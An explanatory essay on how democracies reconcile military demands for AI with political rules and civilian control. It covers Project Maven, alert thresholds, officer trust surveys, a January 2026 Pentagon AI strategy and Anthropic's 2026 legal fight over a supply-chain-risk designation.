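# Reconciling military requirements with political guidelines on AI, and keeping civilian control

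## Who decides what: civilian control, military requirements and political rules

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software the armed forces use for tasks that once required a person's eyes or judgment, such as finding vehicles in drone footage, ranking targets or guiding a weapon. Commanders want it to be fast, dependable and available in combat with few restrictions. Governments and legislatures write rules on how forces may use it. These rules sometimes conflict with what commanders want, and in a democracy the armed forces may not resolve the conflict alone. Under the principle of civilian control, elected leaders and the officials answerable to them decide whether and how force is used.

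A political guideline here means a rule or principle on military AI that a government, legislature or alliance sets, whether binding or not. A military requirement is a formal statement of what a system must be able to do, under what conditions and how well. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, whose Department of Defense (the Pentagon) now calls itself the Department of War.

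### What military AI does

In target recognition, for example, engineers show a program many thousands of images in which people have marked the tanks, trucks and buildings, and adjust it until it marks new images much as the people did. The program draws a box around each object, labels it and scores how well it fits the label. Somebody has to choose the minimum score that triggers an alert to the operator. A low threshold produces false alarms, such as a bus labeled as a rocket launcher, while a high one lets real launchers go unreported. Better training reduces both kinds of error, but whoever sets the threshold still has to trade one against the other.

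A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a person to decide on. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Some shipboard guns that shoot down incoming missiles have worked this way for decades without modern AI. General language models, the kind behind public chatbots, summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. Unusually for military technology, commercial firms build them for general use and the armed forces look for uses afterwards, so the military did not write requirements for them beforehand.

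Project Maven, the best-known American program, began as target recognition. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started it with a memorandum in April 2017. Drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch, so the first Maven software marked people, vehicles and buildings to help analysts find the frames that mattered. The program has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which runs mainly on software from the data company Palantir. The system puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map. A user can pick out a detection, nominate it as a target, see which units could strike it and send the file on for approval. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that such software had helped find targets for American air strikes in the Middle East that month.

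Used like this, Maven is a decision-support system, because a person approves the strike. If the same recognition program guided a missile toward whatever it labeled a launcher, without a person approving the strike, it would be part of an autonomous weapon system. The category depends a good deal on what people connect the software to, which is one reason political rules have to cover more than the software itself.

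### Three accounts of civilian control

The political scientist Peter Feaver has described the basic task as reconciling "a military strong enough to do anything the civilians ask them to" with one that does only what civilians authorize. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, places this task within a chain of delegation in which voters give authority to a government, which gives the military the job of using force. At each step, the people lower down know more about the work, but those above them remain in charge. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, still posed the problem in much the same terms.

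Blankshain cites the scholar Lindsay Cohn, for whom civilian control requires more than obedience. Civilians must also have the institutions and authority to give orders, and be free of undue influence while they frame them. In *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, Risa Brooks treats control as a continuing process of oversight, since open defiance is rare in democratic militaries. She judges that very few democracies have fully developed that process.

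American officers are taught the account of civilian control in Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what Huntington called "objective control", civilians decide when and why to use force, officers plan and run the operations, and neither side interferes in the other's decisions. In exchange for their autonomy, officers stay out of politics; Huntington wanted them "politically sterile and neutral". In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), Risa Brooks shows that this ban covered an officer's own reasoning about how politics might affect a strategy, as well as party activity and public advocacy. Officers still had a duty to the state to speak up for the needs of military security, report what each course of action would mean in military terms, and carry out the decision even if it "runs violently counter to" their judgment. For Maven, this division of labor would mean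 that ministers decide whom the country is fighting and for what purpose, while officers choose the software and its alert setting.

All of this depends on a clear line between political and military matters, and Brooks doubts that one exists. Her example is General Stanley McChrystal, who pressed for more troops during President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. Ten years later, he explained that the war had been the civilians' responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed the troops to reach his operational objectives. Officers who think this way can give sound technical advice that does not serve the political purpose. Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) goes further and links Huntington's influence to American failures in long counterinsurgencies. That link is hard to prove because those wars went badly for many reasons, but Brooks's narrower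 point about how officers give advice does not depend on it. Her point also applies to software, because an alert setting that lets through more false alarms can lead to more bystander deaths, and the minister will have to answer for them in public.

Feaver was unwilling to rely on officers' professional ethic. In *Armed Servants* (2003), he borrows the principal-agent model from economics, which deals with people who hire somebody better informed than themselves. The civilian is the principal and the military is the agent. Harnly explains that an agent who does the task by the principal's criteria is "working", and one who does it by his own preferences is "shirking". Even an energetic commander can shirk in this sense. Civilians reward working with more autonomy and punish shirking with less.

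According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the harder it is for civilians to monitor an agent, the less closely they do it. They are then less likely to notice and punish shirking, so the agent has less reason to work. AI plausibly makes monitoring easier in some ways and harder in others. A system like Maven can record each detection and each click, which makes checking easy for anybody able to read the record. But few ministers or legislators can read it, and the officers and contractors who run the system know far more about it than the civilians above them.

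Close monitoring has its own drawbacks. Blankshain summarises a study by Risa Brooks of the planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion, when Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld and the military disagreed sharply over reform of the forces. Civilians were in charge and lines of authority were clear, but the tactics used to maintain that control cut short discussion between civilians and the military and narrowed the range of views that reached top leaders.

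Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) challenges Huntington directly. Cohen calls objective control the "normal theory" and defines it, as quoted in The National Interest's *Fighting Men*, as keeping soldiers away from politics and giving them "as free a hand as possible" in their own field. The book follows four wartime leaders who ignored this theory: Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. They used what Cohen calls an "unequal dialogue". Both sides spoke bluntly, but nobody doubted that the civilian had the final word, as the Claremont Review of Books stresses in its review of the book. None of the four simply dictated, and all of them promoted officers who disagreed with them.

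Cohen gave two examples from Churchill's wartime leadership in a PBS NewsHour interview, *Conversation Supreme Command*. In January 1941 a British exercise ended with a German invasion force doing alarmingly well. Churchill asked how many ships and aircraft the planners had given the Germans, what losses they had assumed and where the fuel had come from. These details mattered because the war cabinet was about to decide whether to send tanks to North Africa or keep them at home, and that depended on how real the threat of invasion was. The other example concerned "Window", the code name for chaff that blinded German radar. The bomber commanders wanted to use it to save crews, but the air defense commanders objected that the Germans would learn the trick and use it over British cities. The professionals could not agree and no expert answer existed, so the question went to the prime minister.

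Setting the alert threshold on a recognition program resembles the wartime dispute over Window, the foil strips dropped to confuse radar. One officer wants the threshold low to avoid missing a launcher, while another wants it high to avoid overwhelming the analysts with false alarms or bombing a bus by mistake. Evidence alone will not settle how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed launcher. In Cohen's view a minister may ask about the threshold, whereas Huntington's view leaves the question to the officers.

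A weakness of Cohen's evidence, as Blankshain notes, is that he picked cases in which civilian probing turned out well. They show that civilian intervention need not do harm, but not how often it does. Cohen answered the worry that most leaders are no Churchill by pointing to Lincoln, who had almost no military background and managed by asking basic questions about what the army was trying to do and how.

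In a later article on President George W. Bush's 2006 decision to send more troops to Iraq, Feaver divided the wider debate between "professional supremacists", who worry most about civilians mismanaging a war, and "civilian supremacists", who worry most about civilians failing to direct it. The two camps disagree about how far civilians should defer to officers, but there is little dispute that civilians have the last word. Eight former secretaries of defense and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, wrote in an open letter, *To Support and Defend* (War on the Rocks, 2022), that civilians have "the right to be wrong". Civilians can defer to officers without giving up that right, as long as they choose to defer. Friend and Weiner (2022) argue that control means little unless civilians routinely make choices of their own, and a minister who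 has never heard of the alert setting has not chosen to leave it to the officers.

Events in 2025 showed that obedience is an incomplete measure of civilian control. Within two months of returning to office, President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, among others. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, Rosa Brooks (2025) concludes that the civilians were "most assuredly controlling the military", but finds the dismissals disturbing because officers learned from them that displeasing the president ends a career. This matters because Cohen's dialogue depends on officers being willing to argue with civilian leaders.

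### From a law to an order

Suppose a government must decide whether its army may rely on software like Maven's to find trucks carrying rocket launchers, and what has to happen before anybody fires at one. Different people draft the answer at each step.

Law comes first. International law lets forces attack only military targets and obliges them to take precautions to spare civilians, and no single government can rewrite it. Congress can forbid a use of the software, attach conditions to it or refuse to fund it. Changing a statute takes both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. The framers deliberately split authority over the military between the president and Congress because they feared a standing army under one person's control. Huntington's *Civilian Control and the Constitution* argued that this design, meant to secure civilian control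 in the eighteenth century, "frustrates it now". Harnly credits the political scientist Deborah Avant with amending Feaver's model to give the military two principals, the president and Congress. Blankshain quotes the defense scholar Mackubin Owens as saying that when the branches disagree, the military tends to side with whichever favors its own views, though never to the point of disobeying the commander in chief.

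Political guidelines rank below the law. The president can issue them to the whole executive branch, and the secretary of defense can issue them to the department. Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, is an example of a department guideline. For the launcher trucks, the secretary might require an officer to confirm each detection with a second source. The secretary can drop that rule, and the president can order it dropped.

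The army's staff now has to turn this into a military requirement. It might specify that the software find launcher trucks from a given height, by night and in dust, with a set limit on false alerts per hour, and that it hold each file until an officer has entered the second source. The armed service that will use a system normally drafts the requirement, and senior officers and civilian officials approve it. The secretary can overrule them. Congress also has a say, because it controls the size, equipment and organization of the forces. Changing a requirement is slower than changing a policy, since engineers may have to rebuild and retest the product. How well civilians and officers communicate matters as much as rank. Risa Brooks, drawing on the work of the scholar Anit Mukherjee, writes that India's civil servants are firmly in charge of the military but often discount its expertise, which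 harms procurement and planning.

Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force. Officers draft them with help from military lawyers, and the president and the secretary of defense control them. The rules might allow strikes on launcher trucks in open country but require a general's approval for any strike near a hospital. A commander in the field may tighten the rules for the troops below but has to ask superiors to loosen them.

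The commander's order comes last, for example to strike the launchers in a valley tonight after a drone crew has looked at each one. Operational orders run from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commanders, the officers who direct US forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises and passes orders along but is not in the chain of command. An officer's commission carries a duty to obey the president (NDU Press, 2017), and the officer's oath is to the Constitution. In practice, according to the War on the Rocks letter, officers must carry out a lawful order they think unwise and refuse an unlawful one.

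Each level may narrow but not widen what the level above allows. Information also has to go up the chain, because commanders are the first to learn that a rule is unworkable or a product unreliable. A gap in the middle of the chain is easy to overlook. For example, if the requirement leaves out the field for the second source, the secretary's rule still applies, but compliance depends on a tired officer remembering it.

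### How firmly each rule binds

The same rule, such as a requirement that a person confirm every target, can appear in a statute, a department directive, a memorandum or a contract, and how binding it is varies greatly among them.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can change or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | The president, the department and everyone else it covers | Congress, by another statute |
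| Department directive | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | The department's civilian and military staff | The secretary or deputy, without a vote in Congress |
| Memorandum | Any official with authority over the matter | The people under that official | The signer, a successor or anyone higher up |
| Contract term | The department and a supplier | Those two parties | Both by agreement; the term usually lapses with the contract |

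A president can set aside any of these alone except a statute. Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces, requires the secretary of defense to be "appointed from civilian life". When Donald Trump chose James Mattis, a retired Marine general, that meant at least seven years out of uniform for senior officers, and Mattis had not waited that long. Friend recounts in *Mightier Than the Sword* that no president had asked Congress for an exception in six and a half decades. Trump had to ask for one, and Congress agreed. Courts can also strike down a policy or order that breaks a statute, although they hear few cases about military operations.

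Department staff may feel as bound by a directive as by a statute, since ignoring it puts their careers at risk. But a directive least restrains the senior officials who can rewrite it, for good reasons or bad, without asking anyone outside the department. It can also provide for waivers.

A memorandum's reach depends on who signs it. One from the president can direct the whole executive branch, while one from an office head reaches a few dozen people. Officials use memoranda to start projects quickly, as Robert Work did with Project Maven, or to set priorities, as the Pentagon did in a 2021 memorandum on its Responsible AI tenets. Memoranda also lose influence quickly, because a new secretary can replace one in an afternoon or leave it in place and stop following up on it.

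A contract term rests on a bargain instead of on rank. A supplier might promise a certain accuracy, or the department might agree not to use a product for some purpose. If the department breaks a term, the supplier can seek a remedy under the contract, but it cannot give orders to a soldier. The two parties also cannot agree to something that a statute forbids. The US government can usually end a contract for its own convenience, and if it then buys from a rival, the terms are whatever the rival accepted.

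## Finding where commanders' needs and political rules conflict

A commander who says a rule gets in the way may mean that it bans a weapon the unit needs, or only that an approval takes a week. These complaints need different remedies, but people arguing about military AI often treat them as one. Officers also want some limits themselves, although the conflict is usually described as one between soldiers and politicians.

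### The case against restrictions

Much of the military case for AI is about time. A truck carrying a rocket launcher may fire and drive off within minutes, and a late strike hits an empty field or people who have since stopped there. Software shortens the search for such targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where twenty people using the Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. US forces relied on Maven again in the 2026 war against Iran. Each check that a political rule adds uses up some of the time the software saves.

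Jamming is a harder problem because an operator who must approve each attack needs a link to the weapon, and an enemy with a strong enough transmitter can block it. A drone that loses its link can turn back, carry on to a target the operator has already approved, or look for a target by itself. If a person must approve every attack, only the first two are allowed, and neither helps much against a launcher that has moved. US policy does not require approval of each attack; Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate" human judgment. Some governments and campaigners want a stricter rule, which would in effect ban the weapon wherever jamming is constant.

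Enemies may also accept fewer limits. Seraphin and Miles write in *Toward a Balanced Approach* that China and Russia are developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and have a record of disregarding the ethical questions that Americans debate. China gave the United Nations a paper in 2022 that favored safety and control in military AI, but it has not adopted formal principles of its own, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. An enemy's freedom from limits matters only where the enemy gains something by it, and an army gains little from software that attacks buses, even if no rule forbids it.

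A human check does not guarantee a better decision either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's civilian leaders adopted much of this case in January 2026. They issued three memoranda on January 9, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave a speech on January 12, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Speaking at the rocket company SpaceX, Hegseth called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report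 shows* (2026). He also blamed a "risk-averse culture" for keeping the best American technology from the troops, according to Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI, drones and space*.

Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), one of the three memoranda, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for getting a system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend, and if he meant that, he accepts software that sometimes does the wrong thing. In a Pentagon memorandum the word could also mean agreement among offices, in which case he accepts that some offices will not have signed off. A program manager deciding whether a product is good enough would want to know which he meant.

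The memorandum's orders are more precise. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and monthly reports on how fast the main projects delivered. An official who refuses the department's AI office data it has requested must justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth listed security authorizations, testing, certification, contracting and hiring among the "blockers" to eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. That language conflicts with the limits that the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon later fought over.

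Hegseth gave no figures for either risk, so his ranking is a judgment, which an elected government's defense secretary is entitled to make. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, see the initiative as changing who holds decision-making authority. It also reverses the roles one might expect, because a civilian is pressing the armed forces to accept more risk. The weak point is that all the blockers are on a single list. Dropping a redundant approval does not reduce safety, but dropping a test may mean that troops discover the fault in combat.

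### The case for restrictions

The law of war sets some limits that bind an army however fast its enemy moves. The Belfer Center's study group at Harvard argues that the rules for autonomous weapons and decision-support systems are still unfinished. This makes armies more likely to violate their duties to hold combatants accountable, keep force proportionate and spare civilians. Accountability matters to commanders too, because an officer who ordered a strike has little to offer an investigator if nobody can reconstruct why the software chose a house.

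The evidence on how AI targeting affects civilians is mixed. The Belfer Center expects better software to reduce mistaken identifications, and describes systems that pause an attack when they detect people passing through the target area or symbols on humanitarian sites. This supports requiring such safeguards, but it does not support keeping AI out of targeting altogether.

Escalation is the one area where delay itself may be useful. If two ships exchange fire by mistake and their crews need an hour to prepare a second salvo, the two governments have an hour to talk. Systems that respond within seconds remove that hour. A commander may see the hour as lost time, but a minister trying to end the crisis needs it.

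*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, a thousand in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. Respondents rated how appropriate it was for the military to use AI in six ways, from reading satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last was the least popular in every country. People were fairly permissive about the other uses, and those who expected AI in general to benefit society were the most supportive. Moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous weapon. A government could cite these results as evidence of public support for limiting that weapon, but hardly for limiting the use of AI to read satellite images.

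Public consent also depends on how the question describes the weapons, so ministers should check a poll's wording before treating it as permission. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews an American experiment from 2015 in which 61% supported autonomous weapons described as protecting US soldiers and working better than the alternatives. Support was 41% when the weapons were described as being for offensive use and no more effective than the alternatives.

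The last argument for restrictions addresses the commanders' complaint. The Pentagon's leaders wrote in the foreword to the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) that the framework "helps to eliminate uncertainty and hesitancy" and so lets the department move faster. They added that building in ethics from the start would keep allies' trust. If they were right, much of the conflict between speed and rules would disappear.

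### What officers say

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, has done the most direct work on officers' trust in AI. In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services will draw their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine short accounts of a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against a peer enemy, and rated their trust from one to five after each. The accounts varied at random in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much a person controlled it, how many civilians died and who regulated it. This conjoint experiment let Lushenko estimate each feature's average effect on the rating.

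Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, converted the ratings from a five-point scale to a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.25 equals one point on the original scale. The main effects were as follows.

| Change in the account | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0 to 2 | −0.31 |
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human control | −0.09 |
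| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths changed officers' trust by more than one point on the original scale, while autonomy changed it by about a third of a point. Trust in fully autonomous systems still averaged 0.59, slightly above the midpoint, so the officers were wary of these systems but did not reject them. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust further. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no measurable difference. Officers trusted systems under American regulation about as much as those under international rules.

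The sample was small, with nearly one hundred officers giving over eight hundred ratings, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Lushenko acknowledges there that the officers do not represent the whole force. They also answered without the fatigue or danger of combat. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers read about a technology that the Army was using in a war. I would therefore rely on the findings more for battlefield tools than for software used to advise a president.

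A month later, Lushenko ran the same experiment with nearly five hundred cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the technology more than their future commanders did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. Support for limits may therefore fall as this generation rises in rank, unless experience makes them more cautious.

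Finnish officers have a more immediate reason to worry about falling behind, because their country borders Russia. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 students on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025, 69% of those they invited. Many wrote that a human must decide whether to use lethal force and remain responsible for it. Some would let AI give orders to autonomous machines but not to soldiers. The officers were much less willing to confine AI to routine data collection and monitoring. By autumn 2025, most answers favored using AI as widely as possible, on the ground that such limits would give the adversary the advantage. The survey told respondents to assume that each use was legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar, so it cannot show how much legality matters to them.

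Other studies outside the United States reached similar findings. Senior British officers weigh largely the same factors as the Americans, according to Lushenko's summary of a survey at their staff college. Galliott and Wyatt surveyed Australian officer cadets and midshipmen in 2019. Turunen and Keinonen find that officers in the Australian, American and Finnish studies want people involved in decisions and trust a system more once they understand how it works. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), which draws on interviews with British defense practitioners and legal experts, identifies legal accountability as one of the main difficulties in bringing AI into battlefield command.

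Officers in these surveys favor human supervision of lethal force and proof that a system works, and the American officers also favor regulation from outside the military. But they object to bans on whole classes of tasks.

### Does trust speed adoption?

According to the 2022 pathway, responsible practices make people trust a system, and that trust gets the system into use sooner. Lushenko's results support the first claim, since regulation and precision both raised trust. Many of the Finnish officers likewise said they would rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield only after enough testing.

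Kahn and colleagues measured behavior instead of opinion. In May 2025 they had 236 West Point cadets identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. The researchers then gave the cadets advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets relied more on the advice when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, switching in 8.5% of cases, compared with 4.6% when told that testing was still under way.

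The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The cadets had also done better during practice, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. The cadets' advantage did not extend to the opposite error, failing to follow correct advice, where the rates were 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. That measure does not distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

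The second step is weaker. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reported that officers can approve systems they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. This is unsurprising in a hierarchy, where a unit can receive software that none of its members asked for. Distrust may slow target approval later, when operators recheck everything the software produces. None of these studies timed a real program from contract to combat unit, so the claim that responsible practices speed delivery remains untested. The claim that testing helps troops use what they receive is better supported. If so, cutting tests to deliver software sooner could leave more of it unused.

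### Four kinds of conflict

Some rules forbid an effect that a force wants. Seraphin and Miles cite the F-35 fighter, whose export versions have a larger radar signature because Pentagon officials feared the spread of stealth technology. Buyers would presumably prefer a plane that is harder to detect, and rewording the export rule won't give them one. A weapon that picks its own targets when its communications link fails raises a similar choice. Drafters can narrow the disagreement, for instance by allowing the weapon against warships on the open sea and forbidding it in towns. But a political authority has to decide which risks to accept, and a commander who is overruled will still lack the weapon.

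Other rules permit the effect but delay it. Before software can run on a military network, an official must issue an Authorization to Operate, a formal acceptance of its security risks. A second network may require a second authorization for the same product. Hegseth's strategy calls for rapid reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's approval. This is a sensible way to reduce duplication, and better drafting can also set deadlines or let two reviews run at once. But better drafting cannot settle how much testing is enough. Like the alert threshold, that is a political choice about which errors to accept.

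Unclear rules can stop work that nobody meant to stop. In 2014 the US government paused funding for "gain-of-function" research, experiments that change a pathogen's ability to cause disease. Seraphin and Miles write that the pause's broad wording also halted research on whether vaccines would still work against seasonal flu as it mutated. An advisory board later found that only a small share of the research carried enough risk to need special oversight, and after three years officials replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

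Military AI has the same weakness. The twelve experts whom Seraphin and Miles interviewed understood "autonomy" in different ways. Lushenko notes that people use "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably, and that nobody is sure how to measure either. Clearer definitions would help a commander who just wants to know what is allowed. But sometimes negotiators choose a vague phrase because they disagree, and they would have to confront that disagreement to agree on a precise one.

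Even a clear and reasonable rule may not reach the unit in usable form. According to NPR, officials building AI tools for the Pentagon told congressional auditors in 2026 that they needed more access to people who knew the department's guidelines. An engineer who reads that a system should be "traceable" still has to work out which records to keep and for how long. Better drafting helps if it turns the principle into an instruction, but somebody also has to explain it and answer questions. In Britain, each major defense organization has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's AI principles, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) also describes a more detailed policy, JSP 936. Appointing an officer makes it clear whom to ask, but it does not show that anyone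 in a combat unit has read the policy.

If the people who write requirements and those who write policy talked early, they would find many of these problems sooner. Seraphin and Miles, who both work at an institute of the defense industry's trade association, say that the military sometimes develops requirements without close coordination with policymakers or technical experts. They offer the F-35's steering board, which brought all three groups together with foreign partners, as a better model. The F-35 is famous for delays and cost overruns, so the board is evidence that the groups can settle export questions together, but not that they will do so quickly.

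The same complaint can be of different kinds depending on the facts. Suppose a commander says that launcher trucks keep escaping because the secretary requires an officer to confirm each detection with a second source. If the records show files waiting forty minutes for the one officer allowed to confirm them, the army can authorize more officers. If the trucks usually leave before a second drone could arrive, the rule in practice forbids the strike. The secretary then has to choose between keeping the rule, which lets some launchers escape, and relaxing it, which means hitting some trucks that aren't launchers.

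## Settling who may set the limits: ministers, legislators or suppliers

In 2026 a dispute over who may limit military AI went to court. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a legal finding that its products endanger national security. Two courts reviewed the decision under different statutes and reached opposite results.

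The dispute was among civilians, rather than a case of officers resisting politicians. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, are both civilians. Anthropic's executives are civilians only in the everyday sense of not serving in the military, and voters cannot remove them as they can a president. The two sides disagreed over which civilians hold authority over military AI, and how much freedom those civilians must leave a company that would rather not sell.

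### How the deal broke down

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account, which Judge Rita Lin based largely on undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 they began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

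Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, though by January 2026 it allowed other uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see what military users typed.

In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Such a clause, usually called an "any lawful use" clause, lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the supplier's own policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Michael traded emails and draft wording for three months.

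Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allows surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". A better model could remove the objection about weapons, but it would strengthen the one about surveillance.

Hegseth's January strategy then required the clause in the department's AI contracts, and both sides took the argument to the press. When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential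 to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and forbade any company that does business with the military from having "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael, whose memorandum had supplied the case against Anthropic, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

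### Two statutes

Both laws let officials keep a risky supplier out of sensitive government technology. Much of their wording is the same, but the differences mattered in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
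| Safeguards | A written finding that milder measures will not do, and an explanation to Congress | A similar finding, plus notice to the supplier and a chance to reply, which the agency may delay if the need is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington only |
| Outcome | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful on August 27 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it 2–1 on September 25 |

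Congress passed the first law after a foreign intelligence service attacked classified Pentagon networks with malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Neither designation was as broad as Hegseth's post, which banned all commercial dealings with Anthropic. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the § 3252 designation, a contractor could even use a generally licensed Claude model to write software for a national security system. The lawyers later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban. But Hegseth had not withdrawn it, and a contractor who read the post in February could not have known that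 it lacked legal force. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm.

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under § 4713. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling "a resounding victory" in a statement quoted by WFMD, although the court had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful.

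### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Michael had written that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto", and that this alone met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin disagreed, because Section 3252 is aimed at an adversary who secretly tampers with a system, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly while negotiating with the customer they would bind. Lin reasoned that if stubbornness over a contract made a supplier an adversary, the limits Congress had placed on the secretary's power would mean nothing.

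The government's technical case had also weakened by then. Michael's four-page memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn statements that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, that a deployed model does not change by itself, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and argued instead that a future model might contain a hidden flaw. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

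Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress required. He had to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they were inadequate, but he sent six identical notices that discussed none. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

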